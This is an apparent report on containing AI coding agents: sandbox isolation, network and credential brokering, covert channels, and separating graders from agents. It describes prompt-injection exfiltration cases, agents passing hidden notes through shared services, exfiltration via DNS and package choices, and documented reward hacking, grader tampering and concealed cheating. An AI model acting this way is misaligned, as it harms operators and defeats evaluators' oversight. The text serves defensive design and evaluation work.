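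How quickly users received security fixes had little to do with the type of isolation. For Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc, the developers released the fix for each recent flaw on the day they announced it. But Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through twelve releases and was missing fixes for two serious flaws, one of them for at least 90 days. E2B's default for companies that run it themselves had lacked an important Firecracker fix for at least 44 days. Daytona, which has the weakest isolation boundary, had all the recent fixes to its engine. Google usually fixes gVisor before announcing a flaw, so users who kept it up to date had the four most recent fixes 5 to 15 months before the flaws became public.

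The results for Daytona don't represent containers in general, because Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual system-call filter and prevents operators from adding several other protections. Operators can add such protections to all three microVM products, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred this from the source code and did not test every combination. They ran no attacks, and they excluded timing channels and attacks between customers. When they published, they were still planning a second part on how each product is configured, including its network controls, password handling and the origin of its software images. They don't rank the products overall because the missing measurements could reverse the ranking.

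A microVM or gVisor is the better starting point for the payroll company, but the company should also check how soon each engine fix reaches the product. It could run gVisor inside a microVM, so that an agent would have to exploit flaws in two quite different pieces of software to escape, but this setup would have the drawbacks of both.

### Inconvenience as a cost

Developers who find a sandbox too troublesome to use get no protection from it. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people reached through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 had never done so. Most of those 35 had never considered it, while 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis suspects that sandboxes are even rarer among developers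 in general. People who had used a sandbox complained most about recreating their tools and settings, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the host.

Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM for Apple computers, around those complaints. It shares the folder the user starts it in, copies in the agent's settings and keeps the agent's login outside the virtual machine. It had 19 of the 23 features he tested for, as many as Docker's microVM product. The other three products each had 12. He was evaluating his own product, and he checked only whether each feature existed. He reports no start-up time or throughput, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

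Several of SideKernel's conveniences weaken guarantees that a sandbox should give. An agent can destroy anything in the shared folder. When the agent opens a network service inside the guest, SideKernel automatically exposes it on the host, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could abuse this. A command inside the guest also saves installed software and settings for later sandboxes. An agent could presumably run that command itself to make its changes survive a reset.

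The microVM also hinders some kinds of programming. Prasakis could get five products working, and none of them notified programs inside the sandbox when someone edited a shared file on the host, so a tool that rebuilds a program after each edit might miss the change. An agent also can't use a Linux guest to test a program written for the Mac's own interface. Restricting an ordinary Mac process is more practical for that work, even though the process shares the host's kernel.

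### Three arrangements at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products, depending on where the code runs and what the user can judge. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user's computer is not at risk, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. The drawbacks are that Claude's files last for only one session and that it cannot reach files on the user's computer.

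Claude Code needs those files and the user's own tools, and it runs many short commands. Anthropic therefore chose restrictions built into the operating system, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, because they add little delay. It also assumes its users are developers who can read a command. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. This process is the weak point, because a planted instruction or a tired user can lead it to run a command without the restrictions.

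Anthropic wanted a boundary with no such exceptions for the office workers who use Claude Cowork, so it chose a full virtual machine that runs on the hypervisors Apple and Microsoft supply. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Users can share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still hold if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

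At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's control program onto the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the boundary still surrounds everything the agent runs. That is reasonable for the commands the agent runs, but the control program now processes the model's output on the host and is part of the trusted computing base. The virtual machine also hides its contents from the security software that many companies install on staff computers. Anthropic gives administrators logs to collect afterwards, but admits they are no substitute for live monitoring.

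Anthropic reports that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, and that the component that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. Attackers and reviewers have examined those widely used components for years. A company building its own sandbox should probably write as little new boundary code as it can, and spend most of its review time on that code.

### Graphics processors and shared hardware

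The payroll agent's commands don't need a graphics processor. The model does, but it runs on other machines and only sends commands to the sandbox. An agent that trains or tests models needs a graphics processor inside the sandbox, which makes the boundary harder to defend.

A graphics processor can read and write the computer's memory without a request to the kernel for each access. In a container, the agent's programs use the host's driver, so a defect in that large body of code could expose the host. An operator can instead give a virtual machine the whole card and run the driver inside the guest. The host then relies on a hardware unit, the IOMMU, to limit which memory the card can reach. The operator also has to clear the card's memory between jobs and trust that its firmware hasn't changed. Dividing one card among several sandboxes costs less, but the card's hardware and software have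 to isolate the agents from each other.

Ordinary processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, which sandboxes on the same processor may share. One program's activity changes how long another's memory accesses take, so each can learn something about the other by timing its own accesses, without making any forbidden system call. Security engineers call this a side channel when the leak is accidental and a covert channel when it is deliberate.

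Andronchik and Lokhmakov left such channels out of their measurements but cite two earlier experiments. Weissman and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, found that one variant of a processor attack leaked data between Firecracker microVMs but did not work without the virtual machines. Dipta and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments*, used changes in processor speed to recognise activity in Docker, gVisor and Firecracker. Switching from a container to a microVM therefore doesn't remove these channels, because jobs still share the processor. Giving each job its own processor or machine removes many of them but leaves expensive hardware idle whenever the job is waiting.

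### What a slow leak can carry

If a channel remains, its danger depends on how much it can carry and what information the agent has. Suppose the payroll agent works for 72 hours and can signal one bit per second. It could then send 72 × 3,600 = 259,200 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. That is enough for roughly five thousand words of plain text or about a thousand 256-bit keys.

The payroll program is much larger, at 12 million bytes (300,000 lines of 40 characters each), and would take about three years to send uncompressed. A rate limit therefore usefully protects source code and the far larger files that make up a model, but it does almost nothing to protect keys.

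Random noise slows the leak without closing it. Suppose noise flips each bit with probability *p*. By a standard result of information theory, the channel then carries at most

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

useful bits for each bit sent. With one bit in ten flipped, this is about 0.53, and the key takes around eight minutes instead of just over four. Replacing keys often works better. If the company changes a key every 60 seconds, at most 60 of its 256 bits can get out before it expires, which leaves 2¹⁹⁶ possibilities to guess from. The company can also keep keys out of the sandbox altogether, with a proxy that uses them on the agent's behalf.

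### A kernel with a proof

Every boundary described so far relies on a kernel or hypervisor that people have tested but not proved correct. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) presents a machine-checked proof for a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof shows that the C code always behaves in line with an abstract description of the kernel. If the proof's assumptions hold, this rules out whole classes of defects that often let a program take over a kernel, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

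A kernel that behaves as its specification describes could still leak information, because the specification itself might permit it. Murray and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, therefore proved a version of non-interference, following Goguen and Meseguer, for the kernel's C code. If an operator configures the kernel as the proof requires, programs that are forbidden to communicate cannot pass information through the kernel's stored data.

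Both proofs assume that the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code work correctly, and that the compiler translates the C faithfully. Later work checked the compiled program for some processors, so the proofs no longer depend on the compiler there. The information-flow proof doesn't cover timing, so the one-bit-per-second channel could exist on a system for which every theorem holds. It also doesn't cover a bit flipped by faulty memory, or a device that writes to memory without going through the kernel.

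The payroll agent could not move its work straight to seL4, because the kernel provides no ordinary file system or network service and doesn't run Linux programs directly. Engineers can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it. The file request would then go to the guest's Linux kernel and from there to a monitor. On seL4 the monitor can be a separate program with few privileges, so a defect in it would not necessarily expose the rest of the machine. But any disk or network driver that several sandboxes share still has to be correct, and the kernel's proof doesn't cover it.

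The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools, for fewer than ten thousand lines of code. Nobody could verify Linux or a graphics driver this way with reasonable effort. A practical design keeps the part that must be correct small enough to prove, and ensures that the guarantee holds even if everything else fails. The Dafny proof in *Containment Verification* covers a layer above the kernel, so a verified kernel could guarantee some of that proof's assumptions.

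### Hardware designed for containment

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a hypervisor for models that might try to defeat it. The hypervisor would confine the model itself as well as the commands the model sends. They worry that such a model could study the hypervisor and the underlying hardware from the inside, then use what it learned to escape later.

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests and shares their caches. Guillotine would give the model and the hypervisor separate cores and separate memory. The hypervisor could inspect the model's memory and halt its cores, but the model would have no path to the hypervisor's memory and could use a disk or a network only through requests to the hypervisor. The separation would remove the shared cache, so engineers would not have to find and block each way of exploiting it. The model could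 still vary the timing of its requests, and the code that handles them could still be attacked.

Guillotine also includes physical fail-safes, modelled on those in nuclear power stations and aircraft. Operators could disconnect network cables with an electromechanical switch or, in the most extreme case, flood the data centre to destroy the machines. Because these measures need very little software, they are a good basis for guaranteeing that people can stop the agent. However, they cannot recall information that has already left, and somebody has to notice the danger in time.

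*Guillotine* is a design whose start-up time and throughput have not been measured, and it would require custom processors, memory and network hardware. A laboratory with one very capable model might accept that expense. The payroll company, which rents its servers and wants one program repaired, could get part of the benefit today by running the agent's commands on a dedicated machine and using a second machine to control the first one's network connection and power.

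## Controlling the network, credentials and shared services

Even on a dedicated machine, the payroll agent needs a network connection to download packages. It may also need to read the discussion of an earlier change on GitHub, where the company keeps its source code. GitHub allows this only if the request includes a secret token belonging to the company.

### One request, from the agent to GitHub and back

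Network checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. Operators often direct traffic to a proxy, a program that forwards requests, by setting a variable that other programs are supposed to read, but a program can ignore it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale for sandbox enforcement from 0 to 4 and rates this method 1. *Tracekit Box* presents a stricter design in which the agent's microVM has no network card and web requests can leave only through a direct link to a proxy on the host. This design still assumes that the host and the virtual machine monitor work correctly.

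The next step is to turn the name api.github.com into a numeric address. A computer normally sends the name to a name server, which forwards unfamiliar names to the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can therefore see the names looked up under it, and those names can carry data. A 256-bit key takes 52 characters in a 32-character alphabet, and one part of a domain name can hold 63, so a single lookup could leak the key. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent used lookups to reach an outside chatbot. The microVM in *Tracekit Box* can't make lookups. The host looks up names on the allowlist, and looks up any other name only after someone has approved the connection.

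The proxy then checks the address itself and refuses private networks, the host's own addresses and the cloud metadata service, from which a program on a rented machine can often get that machine's credentials. It connects to the address it checked, so a second lookup can't substitute another one. The check is only reliable if the list of forbidden addresses is complete. On many cloud machines the host can't see its own public address, so the operator has to add it by hand. Rules based only on addresses need more upkeep. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such rules for nine agents at a healthcare technology company and notes that they need regular updates because large services keep changing their addresses.

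In *Tracekit Box*, a separate program called the signer, which the agent can't access, decides whether to allow each connection and signs a record of the decision. If the host isn't on the allowlist, the connection also waits up to two minutes for a person's approval. The person can approve a host for the rest of the job, whereas NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends asking for approval every time. Both approaches depend on the person noticing an odd request. The signer's warnings may not help much with this, because in a published demonstration its default rules flagged all 39 connections, so a reviewer couldn't use the flags to tell which ones mattered.

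Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy normally can't read what the agent sends. It can read the server name in the opening message, and it refuses the connection if that name doesn't match the requested host. It decrypts traffic only to hosts for which it holds a secret. GitHub is one of these hosts, so the proxy decrypts the agent's request and adds the company's token. GitHub checks the token and treats the sender as acting for the company.

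GitHub's reply comes back through the same proxy, which removes the token if the reply contains it. The reply may still contain planted instructions. Anthropic uses proxies that can pass replies to a small classifier before the agent reads them. It prefers this to searching logs afterwards, because if planted instructions make an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

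*Tracekit Box* logs every connection that its signer allows or refuses, and the agent has no other route out. If the signer stops responding, the agent can't open new connections. If the system can't save an essential record, it stops the whole job. The demonstration produced 102 signed records, and anyone can check that nobody altered them later. The records don't show what the agent did inside the microVM or what it sent over connections the proxy couldn't read. In all the published runs, the signer also ran under the same user account as the rest of the system, so another program on that account could have forged a record. The system passed all 13 scripted checks, but its evaluation didn't test a capable agent trying to get out.

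### What an allowlist permits

Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com because the product needs to contact Anthropic's models. Two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that entry to steal a user's documents. The user had given Cowork a confidential folder and a file that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret that identifies a customer's account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a document to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage, without needing the user's approval at any step.

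Cowork's proxy allowed the request because its destination was on the list, without checking whose account would receive the file. PromptArmor adds that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's web chat, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which is harder to mislead.

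Anthropic concluded that it should treat each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because the agent can use every function available at that address. Allowing its own API had meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic therefore added a proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry a token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, since such fetches would bypass the rest of the allowlist.

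The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's reason is that its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, while a request's origin can be identified inside the virtual machine. That is a good reason not to put the check on the servers, but a proxy on the host could also identify which virtual machine sent a request. *Tracekit Box* favours the host, because an agent with full control of a virtual machine can disable or deceive any monitor inside it. Anthropic's fix stops an agent that someone has misled, but it works against an agent that has taken over the virtual machine only if something outside still forces traffic through the proxy.

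Other permitted services can pass data on even when the sandbox works correctly. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, cites tests in which agents reached blocked websites through a model provider's search and page-fetching functions. The public module service for the Go programming language fetches code from whatever host a module's name specifies, so an agent could put data in the name and have the service send it to a server the agent chose. *Tracekit Box* acknowledges that the only fix in its design is a smaller allowlist. Maiti lets some agents contact the addresses that programs use to post to Slack and Telegram. Anyone can set up an account to receive messages on those services, so an allowlist alone wouldn't keep the company's data inside.

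An agent can also have too much authority within the right account. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that used only legitimately granted access to cancel a stranger's gym booking, because the service never checked whose booking it was. CoSAI recommends permissions that specify who is acting, the operation, the resource and the conditions. Such a permission could let the payroll agent read one repository with one token, but not create repositories or post comments. To enforce this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and parse requests to GitHub, which adds code to the trusted computing base.

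### Secrets an agent can use without seeing

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running an internal exercise tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they don't establish a general failure rate. Anthropic reports much better results on a benchmark of planted instructions, where attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. But Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user appears to want, and in this case the instructions came from the user. A permission prompt probably wouldn't have helped either, because the employee thought the task was legitimate.

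Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked. A file boundary could have kept the agent from reading the credentials, and an egress rule could have blocked connections to the outside address, whatever the agent believed about the request. The file boundary would still have helped if the attacker had used an account on a permitted service, as in the Cowork case.

Keeping every secret away from the payroll agent would also stop it from reading GitHub. A credential broker solves this by using a secret on the agent's behalf without revealing it. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent sees a random placeholder instead of the GitHub token. The proxy substitutes the real token only in one header of requests to the right host, and it blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read. A stolen placeholder would be useless. The programmer Simon Willison describes the same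 method in Deno Sandbox, a commercial product, and in a tool from the cloud company Fly.

Before Maiti introduced a broker, one agent's shell configuration file held 12 API keys, and any user on another agent's machine could read that agent's stored credentials. The broker is a separate container beside each agent that holds the keys and adds them to requests. Kubernetes, the software that manages these containers, applies network rules to a whole group of containers at once, so if an agent shares a group with its broker, it may be able to skip the broker and contact a permitted service with an attacker's key. Maiti also lets the security-audit agents reach the cloud metadata service, which CoSAI advises operators to block.

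A broker hides a secret from the agent but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the company's token allows deleting the payroll program, the agent can delete it. The company should issue a token for this job alone, limit it to reading one repository, and cancel it when the job ends. Anthropic can similarly revoke a Cowork session token without affecting the user's own login.

Brokers also add new code that can fail. Automated testing of *Tracekit Box* found nine faults, six of them in the network proxy. In the most serious, a request could have sent a real secret to the wrong site while the log recorded only the correct one. The developer fixed all nine faults, and the proxy now rejects such requests.

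### Package services as part of the boundary

If the payroll agent downloads packages directly from a public registry, it can send a message through its choice of packages. Each choice from 1,000 permitted packages conveys about 10 bits to anyone who can see the sequence of downloads, so 26 downloads are enough to send a 256-bit key. A mirror, a copy of the packages on the company's own servers, keeps that sequence inside the company.

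Many mirrors are also caches. They fetch a package from the internet when someone first requests it, then keep a copy. Such a mirror accepts requests from the sandbox and has its own internet connection, so it is part of the boundary. The company has to trust the mirror's code, user accounts and administration pages. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service gains whatever access that service has, as OpenAI's agents did with a package service in 2026.

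Downloading packages before the agent starts is safer. An ordinary program can fetch an approved set and check them against known fingerprints, and the agent then works from a read-only copy with no route to the internet. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, has started to separate downloading from installing. Version 7.0.0 downloads with network access and writable caches, then installs offline with read-only caches (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Sandboxing*). The drawback for the payroll company is that the agent has to stop and ask whenever it needs a package that nobody expected.

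### How agents signal to one another

Two agents can exchange messages through anything they can both write to and read from, whatever its intended purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work alone left notes for one another in a shared package service. Staff erased the notes when they rebuilt the service, but the agents resumed by putting messages in directory names. Such communication often began when one agent saved a note for its own later use and another found it. Some agents changed what they did because of other agents' messages, while others read the messages and refused to take part.

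If the service is a cache, agents can still communicate through it when uploads are blocked. The agent repairing the payroll program could download some of 1,000 obscure packages. The agent reviewing the repair could then request all 1,000 and see which ones arrive quickly because the cache already has them. This method can send up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Agents can also signal through a shared download limit, since one agent can use it up and another will notice that its requests are refused.

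The most thorough remedy is to give each run its own package service and delete it afterwards. One agent then cannot affect another agent's copy, but thousands of short training runs would need thousands of copies. A read-only snapshot takes fewer resources because many agents can share it. The snapshot must stay fixed, so it cannot fetch packages on demand or show agents download counts.

Agents also need separate credentials, because two agents with the same token could leave messages for each other in uploaded files, drafts or account settings. Cowork's session tokens stop uploads to an attacker's account, but two agents working for one user might still be able to read each other's files. Separate tokens help only if each one gives access to different data. If the company wants two agents kept apart, they should not share workspaces, task queues, saved memories or anything else that either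 of them can change. Even then, they might signal to each other through a shared processor.

### Could an attack spread between agents?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Green argues that sandboxed agents with shared storage already have what a worm needs, which is text that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the text on. He points to the notes in OpenAI's package service, which changed what their readers did, and to separate evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating instructions. He says nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild. In a passage that Willison quotes, he suggests that one could spread through email, Slack or shared documents instead of the package cache, and between people's personal agents instead of training runs.

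The notes alone were not a worm, since an agent could follow one without copying it. Each hijacked agent leads to an average of *n* × *h* more, where *n* is the number of agents that read what it writes and *h* is the chance that each reader is hijacked and passes the text on. The attack can grow if *n* × *h* is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1.

If *h* were 0.1%, the single-attempt rate in Anthropic's benchmark results, each hijacked agent would need more than 1,000 readers. At 5–6%, about 20 would be enough. These figures are a rough guide, because the benchmark didn't test instructions that copy themselves. Agents built on the same model may also be vulnerable to the same text. In Anthropic's February exercise, one prompt worked 24 times out of 25, though it came from a user, not another agent. If a self-copying message worked that reliably, two readers per hijacked agent would be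 enough.

Once the agents share no writable storage, *n* is zero for that route, however easily the text takes control of them. An attacker could still plant instructions in a package that many agents read, but those agents couldn't use the storage to infect others. Green's argument then depends on the other routes between agents, such as the payroll repair, where the next agent reads whatever the last one left in the source code. An agent could also reinfect itself. Anthropic warns that instructions saved in an agent's memory or workspace load again each time it starts.

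Personal assistants are harder to protect because reading and sending messages is a large part of their job. Anthropic had a small version of this problem when its staff posted the February prompt on Slack to discuss it. After someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, the staff added a marker to the thread to show whether an agent had picked it up. An operator can lower *n* by requiring approval before an assistant writes to a new person, and *h* by using better filters. But *n* would reach zero only if no other agent ever read what the assistant writes.

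## Keeping scoring and reward out of reach

The payroll agent can usually access the tests that decide its score, even when it can't reach the internet or other agents, because the tests are in the same folder as the code it is repairing.

### From the task to the training update

In a training run, the score travels along this path:

task → agent → submitted work → grader → stored score → training update

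The agent receives a description of the fault and a copy of the program, edits the copy and submits the changed files. The grader runs the changed program on known cases, compares the results with an answer key and stores a score, which the training software uses to adjust the model. An evaluation works the same way but ends once the score is stored. An agent could interfere at almost any point in this process.

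| Part of the path | What an agent could gain by reading it | What an agent could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | a finished repair left in the version history | remove a requirement |
| Test files | the cases its code has to handle | weaken or delete a test |
| Answer key | the answers | substitute its own program's results |
| Grading process and its tools | answers held in memory | make every comparison succeed |
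| Clock | little | make slow code look fast |
| Logs and test reports | which hidden cases it failed | record passes that never happened |
| Stored score | feedback for its next attempt | write its own score |
| Human or model rater | the rater's preferences | sway the rater with text in the work |

Designers usually think first of protecting the test files and the answer key. *Who Grades the Agent?*, a 2026 analysis of coding benchmarks, adds the tools that the tests run, the files they read and the reports they produce. If an agent has altered one of those tools, a correct test can still produce a false report. The paper found that many benchmarks let the agent alter the environment where its work is graded.

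### Tampering with a grader and satisfying a bad one

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. Let *S* be the state of the world, and let *R* turn that state into a number according to some rules. The designers have rules *θ*\* in mind, but the grader applies rules *θ*ₜ at time *t*:

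intended reward = *R*(*S*; *θ*\*)

observed reward = *R*(*S*; *θ*ₜ)

The designers rely on certain conditions to keep *θ*ₜ in line with *θ*\*, such as the agent leaving the grader's code alone. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences *θ*ₜ by breaking one of those conditions. It can also leave the reward function alone and corrupt the information that function receives about *S*, for example by falsifying a test log. Everitt and colleagues exclude from tampering a third way of earning unintended reward, which they call gaming, where the agent does well under the reward function exactly as it stands.

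They use a small grid world to illustrate tampering. The agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Each diamond should add 1 point and each rock should subtract 1. Two squares hold these values, and stepping on a square flips the sign of its value. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is −1.

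The same distinction applies to the payroll repair. Suppose the tests check that employees who change departments receive at least the correct pay, but don't check for overpayment. One agent edits the tests to always pass. Another leaves the tests alone and makes the program add $1,000 to the pay of everyone who changes departments. Both get full marks without fixing the fault. Moving the tests out of reach stops the first agent but not the second, because the second agent's program does satisfy the tests. The company can stop the second agent only by writing better tests.

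Evaluators have encountered the second problem in practice. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published an audit for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. In one of CAISI's cybersecurity benchmarks, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server. Some agents instead crashed the server with a generic flood of requests, and the grader accepted the crash as a solution, which it would have done even if it had run on a distant machine. At least 4.8% of the logs contained a success of this kind.

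A sandbox should prevent a little more than what Everitt and colleagues define as tampering. It should also stop the agent from reading the answer key, which changes neither the scoring rules nor their input. In their analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it is able to and if doing so raises its observed reward. A sandbox removes the ability to tamper, whereas the solutions they propose redesign what the agent optimises so that it doesn't benefit from tampering.

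In one of their designs, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from rewriting that function. But if the grid's initial settings mistakenly reward rocks, an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user who would make it, and keeps collecting rocks. A variant that plans as though its reward function will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the squares. Under their assumptions, this holds however capable the agent is. But developers would have to know that a trained model has the prescribed objective. They can't yet verify this, and the case for sandboxing starts from that limitation.

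### How often agents reach for the grader

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three questions about a test run: what shortcut was available, what the agent did about it, and whether the score still supports the claim people want to make. It notes, for example, that an agent may have been able to read a hidden test without anyone being able to tell whether the test influenced its work. Audits of benchmarks mostly answer the first question, and reviews of agents' logs mostly answer the second.

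The audits found shortcuts in nearly every benchmark they examined. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that an agent built to exploit graders scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use) without solving a single task. These scores measure how vulnerable the benchmarks were to deliberate exploitation, not how often an ordinary agent would try it.

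*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) identifies several causes of such weaknesses. Many benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same file system or process. Several, including the widely used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, based their scores on output that the agent could influence. Others left the correct answers where the agent could find them, or ran text that the agent had influenced as if it were the grader's own code. Agents also had full administrator rights and an open network connection inside their containers, which made all of these faults worse.

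METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, looked at what agents did with such opportunities. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mainly concerns OpenAI's o3. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs, meaning that it pursued a high score in a way the designers did not intend. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, including every run of one task.

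The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. METR suggests that this made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and METR connected the model to its tools differently. Still, it gives developers a reason to hide the scoring code as well as write-protect it.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR added instructions to one task, such as to solve it in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned to reward hack in most runs, including 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research. Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this, because when METR asked o3 whether one such plan followed the user's intention, it answered no all ten times.

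METR's rates are probably too low. METR compared two detection methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A check for suspiciously high scores found three cases and a monitoring model found four. Two cases were found by both, so the methods found five in total. The usual capture-recapture estimate from these counts is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 cases. That estimate assumes the methods miss cases independently, but both would probably miss the subtlest ones, so the true number could be higher.

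Other reviews reported very different rates, largely because they counted different things. Hamin and Edelman counted only successful cheating. They found at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs in which an agent had looked up a later version of the code, and another 0.2% in which it had passed by disabling assertion checks. AISI counted attempts, including any action outside a task's permitted scope. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports attempts by every model tested on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4's attempt rate was 14.1%.

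AISI also found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Asking the agent how it got its score is therefore a poor substitute for controlling what it can access. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found explicit cases from two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the problem isn't confined to one developer.

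The most direct evidence about training comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it was allowed to query but not read. It found a fault that gave it access to the library, copied the library into its submission and received a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

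OpenAI then reviewed the models' written reasoning from earlier runs. Agents probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often during part of one training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the breach. Probing was especially common when the tools an agent expected were missing or broken. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in version history. Some agents also tried to hide how they had obtained an answer by altering their logs or inserting code into the grader's container. OpenAI saw no case where these attempts changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

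A developer could respond to reward hacking by using a monitor to detect it and lowering the score whenever it is found. METR warns that this also rewards hacks too subtle for the monitor to catch, and suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring setup, then fixing them. When the fault is in access to the grader, developers can do much of the fixing once, in the design.

### Grading on a separate machine

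A sound design never lets the agent and the grader share a working environment. For the payroll repair, it has five steps.

1. Freeze the submission. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, software outside the sandbox stops its processes and copies out only the declared files, up to a fixed size. It records a fingerprint of the copy so that anyone can detect later changes. This takes seconds, but the company has to decide beforehand exactly what counts as the work. That is easy for edited source files and awkward for a task such as setting up a running server.

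2. Destroy the working environment. Background processes and altered tools disappear with it. So do partly built versions of the program that would have made grading faster, and any evidence that the company hasn't already copied to another machine.

3. Rebuild on a separate machine from declared inputs. The grader starts with a clean copy of the original program and the approved packages, then adds the agent's changes. It takes the tests and build settings from the clean copy. This is likely to be the most expensive step. If rebuilding and testing took five minutes, 10,000 training attempts would need about 833 machine-hours. Some honest repairs will also fail because they depend on something that the agent installed and forgot to declare.

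4. Run hidden tests. The repaired program runs in a sandbox of its own, with no network. A checker on the other side of that boundary sends it cases, times it and compares the results with the answer key. The company may have to rewrite tests that call the program's internal functions, and it has to keep producing new cases.

5. Return only a score. The checker sends a single number, in a fixed format, to a store that the agent and its submission can't reach. The agent loses the error messages that would help it correct the repair, so the company should give it a separate set of practice tests to run as often as it likes.

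The boundary in step 4 matters even when the grader has its own machine. In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast numerical routine, which the grader ran in the same process where it had already calculated the correct answer. The submitted code found that answer and returned it, and also disabled part of the timing. A clean machine would not have helped, because the agent's code would still have run in the process that held the answer.

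Every grader still has to accept the submission, which may contain an attack on the grader. *Who Grades the Agent?* points out that graders for programming competitions have long had to deal with entries that fill the disk or produce enormous output during compilation. Limits on time, memory and disk space handle these with little overhead. The checker should also treat the program's output as plain data in a very simple format, and fail anything that doesn't fit. If a submission might take over the grading machine, the company needs a fresh machine for each one, because otherwise that submission could decide the scores of all those after it.

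A model that grades the work is harder to protect because the text it has to judge can also mislead it. A comment in the payroll code could contain an instruction to award full marks. The company can remove comments before grading, give the grading model no tools, and prevent its grade from overriding a failed test. These measures don't make the model immune, and a human rater can be persuaded in a similar way.

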